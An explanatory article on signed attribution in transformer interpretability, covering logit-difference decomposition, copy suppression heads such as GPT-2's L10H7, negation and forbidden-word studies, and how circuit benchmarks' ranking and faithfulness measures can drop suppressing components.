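# Signed evidence accounting: tracking what pushes a model toward or away from an action

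## What does it mean to push a model toward or away from an action?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers use these models to build agents, which are programs where some of the model's text triggers an action, such as sending an email, editing a file or declining a request. When the network produces an action, some of its internal parts have raised the odds of that action and others have lowered them. Signed evidence accounting records both influences, marking each with a plus or a minus, so that a reader can see what opposed the action as well as what favoured it.

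### From text to a choice

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a long list of numbers). A stack of layers then adds more vectors to the embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum of the embedding and every layer's output so far the residual stream. Layers add to the stream but never overwrite it, so a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

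The components that add to the stream are attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a weight, gathers information from those positions in proportion to their weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates.

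After the last layer, the network rescales the stream to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The next token comes from that distribution.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation. Researchers therefore train additional networks that represent a layer's activity with a much larger set of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from these features, while a transcoder learns to use them to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoders in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) have 163,840 features each. Both tools leave a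 reconstruction error, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracks as a separate entry.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that roughly half of the active features in late layers were near copies of single neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs, so an explanation that uses them depends partly on which transcoder the researcher trained.

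"Component" can serve as the general word for any of these parts, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single feature.

### Why an action needs a named alternative

It would be natural to measure a push toward an action by the rise in its logit. This does not work, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that a change in one token's logit may consist largely of a shift across the whole vocabulary, and can even run in the opposite direction to the token's probability. A comparison between two tokens removes the problem. Write z(A) and z(B) for the logits of action A and its alternative B, and Z for the softmax total. Then p(A) = exp(z(A))/Z and p(B) = exp(z(B))/Z, and in the ratio of the two the Z cancels:

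log [p(A) / p(B)] = z(A) − z(B)

The left side is the log-odds of A against B. It is zero when the two are equally likely, positive when A is more likely, and negative when B is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and log-odds of 2 nats mean A is about seven times as likely as B. If A and B are the only options that matter, the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−L)), where L is the log-odds.

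The comparison may also help readers. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) drew on philosophy and cognitive science to argue that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. Their method uses weight of evidence, a log-odds measure also used in forensic statistics.

Real actions usually span several tokens, but the softmax totals cancel only at the first token where the two actions differ. After that, the two texts differ and each has its own totals, which no longer cancel, so many studies score only the first token.

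### One signed term per component

Since the final stream is a sum, the logit difference is a sum as well. Let e be the embedding, c₁, c₂ and so on the outputs of the components, and w the direction in which the final matrix separates A from B (including the fixed gains of the last normalisation). Let ρ be the size by which that normalisation divides the stream. Then

z(A) − z(B) = (w·e + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + …) / ρ

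Each term w·cᵢ/ρ is one component's contribution, in nats, to the log-odds of A against B. A component with a positive contribution is a promoter of A, and one with a negative contribution is a suppressor. The embedding term and any constants built into the network form an offset that belongs to no component. This method is called direct logit attribution, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of it. The same arithmetic applies within an MLP layer, where a transcoder divides the layer's term into one piece for each feature with a nonzero activation, plus the error.

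Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked the identity on models that had to label sentences using examples in the prompt. The sum of the terms matched the model's log-odds with a mean error of about 0.05 nats. In Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers, the log-odds favored the correct label by 0.68 nats on average. Attention contributed +0.66 of this in the last six layers and +0.14 in layers 21–29, while the late MLP layers contributed −0.11.

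In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a particular word and examined the prompts where it used the word anyway. In these failures, on prompts that strongly invited the word, the last MLP layer added 12.4 to the word's logit, while attention in the same layer subtracted 0.8. When the model obeyed, the MLP added 9.7 and attention subtracted 1.2. These figures are contributions to one word's logit, not to the difference between it and another word's, so some of the 12.4 may have raised other words' logits too. The contrast between failures and successes is probably more reliable than the raw size of the contributions.

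The divisor ρ is a fixed number for the run that took place, so the split is exact for that run. But ρ depends on the whole stream, so removing a component changes ρ and every other term. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can matter in a video classifier that is not a transformer but ends in the same kind of normalisation. A contribution that only lengthens the stream has no effect on the output once the network rescales, but the fixed-scale sum still gives it credit. The part of the readout direction responsible for this credit made up 32–44% of the whole. The contributions were also large, with the median block moving the stream by 23.8% of its length.

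Models such as the OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 families need a further correction because they normalise each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a sum over heads that skipped this step came to 3.05 times the true total, compared with 0.9999 times when the step was included. It seems wise to ask whether the contributions add up to the true total before trusting any list of them.

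### Attribution, ablation, patching, probes and monitors

Direct logit attribution belongs to a larger family of attribution methods, which score each component or input for its part in an output. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores inputs. It masks chosen words in a prompt, measures how much the log-probability of a fixed response changes, and divides that change into signed shares that add up to it.

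Ablation means replacing a component's output with a neutral value and measuring what changes. The value may be zero, the component's average over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. The choice matters because zero can put the network in a state that never arises in normal use. When Gao and Gao replaced 24 suppressing heads in Qwen3-4B with their averages, the correct label's lead rose by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 when they replaced 24 random heads.

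Activation patching runs the network on two prompts, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, applied it to models that miscount letters. Their score is positive when the copied activation restores the correct count and negative when it pushes the output away from that count, so the method can reveal components that suppress the correct answer.

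Patching and direct attribution can give quite different results for the same network, because direct attribution credits whichever component wrote to the output last. The heads in layers 21–29 of Qwen3-4B contributed only +0.14 nats directly. Gao and Gao then made a second prompt in which they replaced one example's sentence with one of the opposite class (such as a complaint instead of a compliment) but kept its label. Copying the outputs of twenty of these heads from this prompt into the original run reproduced about sixty percent of the replacement's effect on the lead. Most of the heads' influence therefore reached the output through later components that used the heads' outputs.

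A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as how often a letter occurs in a word, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

A monitor reads a model's activations or outputs and flags its behaviour, for instance when an agent is about to give away a password. The monitor can be a probe or a second language model that reads the first one's output.

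### An email agent

The following case is invented. An agent has drafted a reply and must either send it (action A) or ask the user for confirmation first (alternative B). The offset is zero and four components contribute to the log-odds of sending:

| Component (invented) | Contribution, in nats |
|---|---|
| Head that picks up the user's request to reply | +4.0 |
| MLP layer that favours finishing a task | +1.0 |
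| Head that responds to an unfamiliar recipient | −3.5 |
| MLP layer with a slight lean toward asking | −0.2 |

The net score is +1.3, which gives a probability of sending of about 0.79. Without the −3.5, the net score would be +4.8 and the probability about 0.99. The odds of sending would rise from less than 4:1 to more than 120:1.

A second agent could have the same net score, and the same 0.79 probability of sending the email, with a single component contributing +1.3 and nothing else contributing. Unlike the first agent, it has no suppressor whose loss would make sending nearly certain. In the first agent, further training or an unusual prompt might disable the one head that suppresses sending.

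The deletion here is only arithmetic on the table. In a real network, it would also change ρ, and later components would respond to the missing input, sometimes by compensating for it. Ferrando and colleagues call this compensation self-repair. The 0.99 figure is therefore a reason to run an ablation and does not replace one.

The two agents differ in their gross totals. The first has +5.0 for sending and −3.7 against, while the second has +1.3 for and nothing against. Trędowicz and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their heat maps of video frames, where a patch can score near zero because no layer contributed anything or because the layers' contributions cancelled. To distinguish these cases, they divide the size of the net score by the sum of all the magnitudes. The second agent would get 1.3/1.3, or 1, and the first 1.3/8.7, or about 0.15. They use the ratio to fade out patches where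 the contributions largely cancel. This is reasonable for a tidy heat map, but a safety engineer would want to highlight low ratios instead, because the first agent needs a closer look.

Subtotals can hide a conflict in the same way. The 24 suppressing heads in Qwen3-4B are all in layers 22–34, inside the two groups of attention layers whose direct contributions were +0.14 and +0.66. Those positive subtotals don't show that removing some of the heads in these groups would nearly triple the lead.

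An analysis can lose the −3.5 in other ways. A ranking by magnitude places it second, just behind the +4.0, but without its sign it looks like another cause of the email. A ranking that keeps only the top positive scores drops it. If something in the prompt had held the cautious head's signal at zero, the table would have no row for it. Real networks contain suppressors like the cautious head, including copy suppression heads, which lower the odds of a word the network was about to repeat.

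The example leaves open which existing tools would show an engineer the −3.5, and what form of record would report it with its sign, its size and the named alternative, so that somebody else could check it.

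## How do networks suppress an output they were about to produce?

The best-studied suppressors are two attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found them while studying how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is Mary, the name that appears only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 nats.

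To find which heads directly affected the output, Wang and colleagues ran a second version of each prompt with three unrelated names. They copied one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along the head's direct path to the logits, so that no later attention head could react. They called this variant of activation patching "path patching". Replacing the output of any of three heads sharply reduced Mary's lead. These heads attend to Mary's name and copy it to the output, so they were named "name mover heads". Replacing the output of either of two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero), increased the lead.

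Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attended to names, but they lowered the logits of the names they attended to. To check this, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through each head's weights and flipped the sign of the result. The name was then among the five highest logits 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They called the pair negative name mover heads and speculated that they might make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

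Research on induction heads had already found similar heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the head raises the probability of "Potter". Anti-induction heads find the same earlier passage but lower the probability of "Potter". On repetitive text this makes the prediction worse, just as lowering the probability of "Mary" does in the sentence about the drink.

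### Copy suppression in head L10H7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Copy Suppression* that negative name movers and anti-induction heads had the same function, and that narrow tests made it look counterproductive. They therefore studied head 10.7 (L10H7 in their notation) on OpenWebText, a large collection of ordinary web pages.

Their opening example is the proverb "All's fair in love and war", cut off after "and". Earlier layers predict "love", which has just appeared in the text. At the position of "and", L10H7 matches this prediction against the words so far and attends back to "love". It then adds a vector to the residual stream that points away from "love", which lowers that word's logit and leaves more of the probability for "war". The head needs no information about the proverb, and "war" gains because other components had already given it some support.

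One of the team's two tests that used only the head's weights examined its output-value circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends to a token. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated how L10H7 would change all the logits if it attended to that token alone. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the attended token's own logit should be among those it lowers most. For 84.70% of tokens, it was among the ten lowered most, out of roughly 50,000. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The pattern also held on real text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

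The query-key circuit determines where a head attends by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. The researchers used a token's output vector as the query, to represent a network about to predict that token, and every token's embedding after the first MLP layer as the keys. The strongest match was the token itself in 95.72% of cases. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for its embeddings and output vectors, so a head could produce this result simply by matching similar vectors. But tokens matched themselves much less reliably when the query was also an embedding, so the head seems to respond to a word the network is predicting, not merely to a word that occurs twice.

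The third test measured how much of the head's behaviour on web text this mechanism covers. The researchers deleted everything that L10H7 does apart from copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the network was predicting most strongly, and from each of those they kept only the part that lowers the same token's logit. They then compared the model's predictions with its normal ones using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

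share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

The filters preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect, but this figure depends a good deal on the metric. The share was 82% when measured by the net change in the model's loss, and 45% when measured by the absolute change, where improvements and harms cannot cancel. The filters also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although none scored as high as L10H7. Heads that don't perform copy suppression would therefore probably get some of the same score, and the two weight tests are better evidence that L10H7 performs it.

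The mechanism also reaches a little beyond exact copies. In a passage about "private prisons", for example, the head lowers "prison" as well.

McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on the name task and on repeated random text. Heads that lowered the right name also tended to lower the right token in the repeated text, which supports the view that negative name movers and anti-induction heads are largely the same. Llama-2 7B and 13B also have copy suppression heads, but each has a much smaller effect, and the researchers could no longer divide the Llama heads into positive and negative ones on the name task. The clearer results in GPT-2 Small may be partly due to its size.

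### Why suppression lowers loss

A language model's training loss on each token is the negative log of the probability it assigned to that token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier layers give "love" a probability of 0.6, "war" 0.2 and everything else 0.2. A head then lowers the logit of "love" by 2 nats. After the softmax, "love" has a probability of 0.17 and "war" has 0.42. The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.88 if the next word is "war", but rises from 0.51 to 1.78 if it is "love".

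A push of this size lowers the loss by 0.73 when the copied word is wrong and raises it by 1.27 when the word is right, so it lowers the average loss if the word is right less than about 37% of the time. For a very small push, the threshold is 60%, the probability the model originally gave the word. Some suppression therefore lowers the average loss whenever the earlier layers are overconfident about a copied word, but too much raises it.

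The measurements on L10H7 fit this account. Most heads concentrate probability on a few tokens and make the model more overconfident, while L10H7 spreads probability out and reduces overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues do not conclude that this is why the head exists, since better calibration could be a by-product. Heads like it might form to curb naive copying by earlier layers. They might also offset a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same matrix for input and output, though this would not explain the negative heads in models that use separate matrices.

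Head L10H7 helped on average, but it made the prediction worse on almost as many completions as it improved. On the name task it almost always does harm, because the name that GPT-2 Small is about to copy is nearly always the right one.

### Does the head suppress falsehoods or everything?

If L10H7 suppresses whatever the network is about to copy, it should suppress true statements as readily as false ones. Earlier researchers found that strengthening this head and L11H10 made GPT-2 more likely to recall a fact when the prompt contradicted it, and they described the heads as suppressing the false answer. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and then tested whether that description was right.

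Their prompts stated a falsehood, then repeated the sentence with the answer left out, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 normally copied the false answer, and gave the true one on 412 of 10,000 prompts. When the team multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by ten, the model gave the true answer on 5,274. Multiplying the attention of random heads from the same layers by ten had no such effect.

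The team then replaced each falsehood with the true answer. GPT-2's share of true answers fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the attention by five and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. A larger model, Pythia-6.9B, also fell below 70% at ten, and when it missed the answer it mostly produced "the" or "also". A head that suppressed only falsehoods would not have lowered these shares, so the results are strong evidence for general copy suppression, although a tenfold increase puts a head well outside its normal range.

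Suppressing a false answer also does little to make the model give the true one. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts and 23% of the rest. When the name didn't contain the answer, GPT-2 gave neither the true answer nor the false one in 45% of cases.

### When suppressing heads develop

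Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the name task through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints. Early in training, the models temporarily preferred John, the repeated name, to Mary. In the 160-million-parameter model, the share of prompts on which the model preferred Mary fell to 31.7%, well below chance, before recovering. The model's loss on general text kept falling throughout, so anyone watching only the loss would have missed the dip. The dip also appeared in all nine further runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights.

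The cause was copying without enough suppression to offset it. At the low point, the authors identified 21 heads that favoured the repeated name and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. This improved Mary's score relative to John's by 0.80 nats. When they changed the name that these heads read at John's first mention, the heads' contribution moved towards the new name, which confirmed that they were copying.

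At this stage, the head that lowers John's logit in the finished model gave 0.9% of its attention to John's second mention and had almost no direct effect on that logit. A thousand steps later it gave that mention 85% of its attention, and by the end of training 93%. Dahiya and Blondin then moved the finished head's weights into the early model without changing anything else. The average score for Mary against John rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which closed 35% of the gap to the final model's score. In the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, the same transplant closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

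The finished models do not depend on this one head. Replacing it with its average output in the smallest model lowered Mary's score by 2.66 nats, but Mary still scored higher than John on 78% of prompts. Two GPT-2 training runs and the OLMo-1B model also failed at the task early in training and succeeded later, but the detailed account of copying followed by suppression holds only for the three Pythia models. Why copying comes first is unknown. Suppression may have no use until there is something to suppress, or the order may come from the training data.

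### Negation and forbidden words

Copy suppression responds to what the network is about to repeat, but sometimes the prompt itself rules an answer out, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, often gave the excluded answer anyway. On questions they had answered correctly without "not", they gave the same answer to the negated version between 37% and 71% of the time, and more often when they had been more confident in the original answer.

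The team then studied Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google, on 1,540 pairs of questions where adding "not" had made it switch to another answer. They picked the five heads whose attention changed most when "not" was added, and replaced their outputs with those from the plain question. The log-probability gap between the new answer and the original one moved 21.4% of the way back to its value in the plain question. Doing the same with five random heads from the same layers moved it only 2.1% of the way.

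Not all five heads are suppressors, because the researchers chose them by the size of the change in their attention, regardless of direction. L25H8 supports answers of the right category, such as cities. L31H13 normally reads "Spain" and supports "Madrid". Under negation, its attention to the tokens that identify the answer drops from 36% to 9%, so it opposes "Madrid" mainly by supporting it less. In failures, its attention falls only to 17%. L10H7, by contrast, writes against a word. A table of contributions for the negated question alone could show L31H13 as a weak promoter of "Madrid", so measuring how much its support fell requires a comparison with the plain question.

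A network can also change its answer by promoting a new one instead of suppressing the old one. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these two routes in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They read the outputs of the middle attention layers as scores over the vocabulary, and had another language model label the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring tokens. In more than 80% of examples, at least one of the highest-scoring tokens fitted the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In just over 30%, at least one of the lowest-scoring tokens related to the excluded concept.

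Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger part. That seems right for their prompts, but their percentages count how often a labeller found a relevant word and do not compare the two effects in nats. A labeller could easily miss suppression spread thinly over many tokens. Yoon and colleagues also found both processes in Gemma but did not rank them. Gemma's MLP neurons tended to promote the same answer within a category whatever the original answer was, so they can promote the answer that should be excluded.

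Yoon and colleagues attribute failures to suppression that is too weak and to these fixed favourites, while Zhou and colleagues attribute them to late attention heads that promote whatever usually goes with the named concept, whether or not the prompt contains "not". In Llama-3.1-8B, adding "not" shifted the model's preference between the two candidate answers in the right direction on 97.4% of prompts, but the right answer scored higher on only 50.5%. The second figure rose to 67.8% when the researchers blocked late attention layers from attending to most of the prompt. Both explanations may be correct, since the two groups used different models and prompts.

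Explicitly banning a word also works less well when the model strongly expects that word. In the forbidden-word experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Rana measured how likely the model was to say a word before adding the ban to the prompt. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when that probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. In the 0.8-or-more group, the ban cut the word's probability by 0.90 on prompts where the model obeyed and by 0.19 where it did not. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, which is a case where the word stayed likely.

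Naming the word in order to ban it can even make the model more likely to produce it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Rana also did not find a single attention layer responsible for the suppression. In successes, restoring the whole residual stream at the last layer to its state without the ban raised the word's probability by 0.38, while restoring any one layer's attention output changed it by no more than 0.10.

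### Suppression between features

The evidence in all these cases comes from heads, neurons or whole layers, but suppression also occurs between the learned features that researchers use to describe a network's activity. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question and that lead the model to decline for lack of information. Features for familiar people and things switch off the "can't answer" features.

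When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. His name activates the known-entity features, which send a negative signal to the "can't answer" features. These are active by default, but the signal reduces their activation to zero. With an invented name, Michael Batkin, the known-entity features stay inactive, the "can't answer" features stay active, and the model says that it does not know. The researchers tested this by artificially activating the known-entity features while asking about Batkin, and the model answered that he played chess. They suggested that some ordinary fabrications arise the same way, when a name is familiar enough to switch off the "can't answer" features but the model has no facts to go with it.

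The known-entity features here suppress a refusal and so promote an answer. They act on the "can't answer" features inside the network, before anything reaches the logits. A "can't answer" feature at zero doesn't appear in a list of direct contributions, whereas L10H7 appears there as a negative entry.

### The sign depends on the contrast

Whether a component promotes or suppresses an output depends on which two outputs the analysis compares. Suppose a head lowers John's logit by 2 and changes nothing else. It adds 2 to the logit difference Mary minus John, subtracts 2 from John minus Mary, and leaves Mary minus Alice unchanged. The Pythia head that lowers John's logit therefore promotes the right answer, Mary, although Dahiya and Blondin reasonably call it a suppressing head. In the same task, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers Mary's logit and so suppresses the right answer.

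The experiments with facts show the same heads changing sides:

| Heads and prompt | What they lower | Contrast | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, name task | Mary, named once | Mary against John | − |
| L8H9 in Pythia 160M, name task | John, named twice | Mary against John | + |
| L10H7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 Small, after a false statement | The false answer | True answer against false | + |
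| L10H7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 Small, after a true statement | The true answer | True answer against another word | − |

Comparing only two answers can also hide a shift toward other outputs. Yoon and colleagues took the 256 MLP neurons that scored highest for the switch to a new answer and doubled the changes that "not" caused in them. Both answers became less likely, the original by 8.26 nats and the new one by 1.06, so the new answer gained 7.20 nats on the original without being promoted. Dahiya and Blondin guarded against this by also requiring Mary to gain on an unrelated name that was not in the prompt. Replacing the copying heads still improved the average score in all four models they tested, but the improvement was clearly above zero in only two.

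Averaging over many prompts can also hide a head's effects, because contributions of opposite sign cancel. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B, L24H5, that favoured the false statement when the answer was a place and the fact when it was a language. Its average contribution over the whole dataset was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78. They suggest that earlier studies may have dismissed the head as irrelevant because its average was so small.

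## What is lost when an attribution method ignores the sign?

The near-zero average that made head L24H5 look irrelevant is one example of how an analysis can measure a suppressor and then lose it. Most attribution methods begin with signed scores. The sign disappears later, when researchers rank the scores, discard some of them or add them up. The email agent from the first section had contributions of +4.0, +1.0, −3.5 and −0.2, and each of these steps does something different to the cautious head's −3.5:

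| Step | What the engineer sees | What happens to the −3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by magnitude | 4.0, 3.5, 1.0, 0.2 | It stays in the list but loses its direction |
| Keeping only positive scores | +4.0, +1.0 | It drops out |
| Summing by type of component | Attention +0.5, MLP layers +0.8 | It cancels most of the +4.0 |

Summing is probably the most misleading step for this agent. It makes the MLP layers look more important than attention, although the two attention heads make the largest contributions in the network.

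### Ranking by magnitude

Much of the work on attribution looks for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that can perform a task largely by itself. Researchers describe it as a graph, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 Small has around 10,000 edges, so patching each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes along with its variants, estimates the effect of every patch from a handful of runs:

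score ≈ (a − a′) · g

Here, a is the sending component's output on the original prompt and a′ is its output on an altered prompt. The gradient g is the rate at which the log-odds change with the receiving component's input. With this formula, a promoter gets a positive score and a suppressor a negative one. Some papers, including *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), subtract in the opposite order, which flips every sign, so readers need to check the order before comparing two signed lists. Because the gradient can be close to zero for a component that matters, a variant called EAP-IG, for "integrated gradients", averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

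Both versions produce signed scores, but researchers drop the sign when they select edges. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) builds each circuit from the edges with the highest absolute scores. The procedure in *Beyond Patching* scores a component by adding up the absolute scores of all its edges, so a component with two edges, scored +2 and −2, gets a 4.

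One variant of EAP-IG loses the direction even earlier because it replaces the log-odds with the KL divergence between the network's normal predictions and its predictions after the patch. Removing either a promoter or a suppressor changes the predictions and increases the divergence, so the score doesn't show which one the researcher removed.

Anthropic's researchers studied the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of interacting features. The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune them by magnitude. The pruning program takes the absolute value of every edge, rescales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1, and adds up each node's influence on the output over all paths. It keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence. A strong suppressor survives pruning, and the finished diagram can still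 show its edges as negative. But the influence score has no sign, so two paths that cancel exactly both count in full.

*XU-RS* (2026) uses signed and unsigned scores for different purposes. The method scores the tokens in a prompt for their effect on a model's uncertainty about an answer. Each number in a token's vector has a signed contribution. To rank the tokens, the method squares a token's contributions, adds them and takes the square root, so the result is never negative. To check the arithmetic, it compares the sum of the signed contributions with the true change in uncertainty. The unsigned scores can't be used for this check because they don't add up to the change.

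Some attribution methods produce only unsigned scores. Information flow routes, for example, trace how similar each component's output is to the input of the next, and give every token a non-negative score. *Every Component Is a Lookup* notes that this score is also the same whichever output the researcher wants to explain. Because the score isn't tied to an action or an alternative, it can't show whether a token pushes the model toward an action or away from it.

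### How a benchmark rewards leaving suppressors out

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built it around four tasks, including the name task, and four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. It uses a measure called faithfulness:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here, m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to an altered prompt, and m(N) is its value for the whole network. To get m(C), researchers replace everything outside the circuit C with values from the altered prompt. For the empty circuit, ∅, they replace everything. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the network's preference for the right answer, and 1 means that it recovers exactly the full preference.

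Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, so the benchmark measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It summarises the resulting curve in two ways, where k is the share of edges in the circuit:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. The benchmark's software ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

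Suppose an engineer applies both to the email agent, taking the empty circuit as zero. The whole network has log-odds of +1.3 for sending the email. A circuit made only of the two promoters has +5.0, so its faithfulness is 5.0/1.3, or about 3.85. CPR rewards the circuit for this, while CMD penalises it for being 2.85 away from 1. The rest of the curve follows if each component counts as a quarter of the network:

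| Share of the network kept | Faithfulness, signed ranking | Faithfulness, magnitude ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| 50% | 3.85 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 3.69 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| **CPR** (higher is better) | 2.78 | 1.28 |
| **CMD** (lower is better) | 2.03 | 0.84 |

The magnitude ranking adds the cautious head second, but the signed ranking adds it last, so an engineer who looks at any smaller circuit from the signed ranking will not see it.

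Mueller and colleagues argue that both goals are valid. Earlier researchers had used "faithfulness" to mean two different things, and some had searched for circuits with one meaning in mind and graded them by the other. CPR suits a researcher who wants to know which components encourage a behaviour. CMD suits one who wants the whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the answer. Mueller and colleagues mention cases where the behaviour is undesirable as a use for CMD. A safety engineer studying the email agent would usually want CMD.

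However, CMD does not guarantee that the circuit contains the suppressor. The MLP layer that contributes +1.0 has a faithfulness of 0.77 by itself. The two large heads together have 0.38, which is further from 1. By this measure the MLP layer alone is the better circuit, although it leaves out the strongest promoter and the strongest suppressor. CMD compares net scores, so it can't detect a missing promoter and a missing suppressor that roughly cancel.

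*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out a different weakness in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a faithfulness far above 1 at some sizes can make up for poor results at others. The paper's method leads the benchmark's public ranking with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Since the curve is 1 wide, 5.6 is also its average height, which means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits move the log-odds more than five times as far as the whole network does. Leaving out suppressors is the most obvious way to achieve this, although removing components also changes how the remaining ones behave.

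Arora and colleagues propose an additional measure, compactness, based on how often a circuit still favours the right answer. It cannot exceed 1, so overshooting doesn't raise a circuit's score. The measure also doesn't penalise a circuit for missing a suppressor.

### Unstable signs and the positive-negative ratio

A signed ranking is reliable only if its signs are, and the signs can change between samples of the same data. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) calculated EAP-IG scores on ten such samples in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. For GPT-2 Small on the name task, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, 6.5% did.

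The team tried to filter out unstable edges by bootstrapping: they repeatedly resampled the training data with replacement and recalculated the scores each time. They kept an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score lay entirely on one side of a threshold. The interval seems too narrow, because the formula divides the spread across the ten resamples by √10 when that spread already estimates the standard error. Some unstable edges therefore probably passed.

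The positive-negative ratio rule was the team's response to another problem, which was that ranking by magnitude seemed to select too many suppressing edges. The rule sets a minimum share of promoting edges. For a circuit of 100 edges and a ratio of 0.6, it first takes the 60 edges with the highest signed scores and then fills the other 40 places by absolute value. The effects on CMD, where lower is better, were mixed on the validation data:

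| Model and task | Magnitude ranking | With the ratio rule | With unstable edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, names | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

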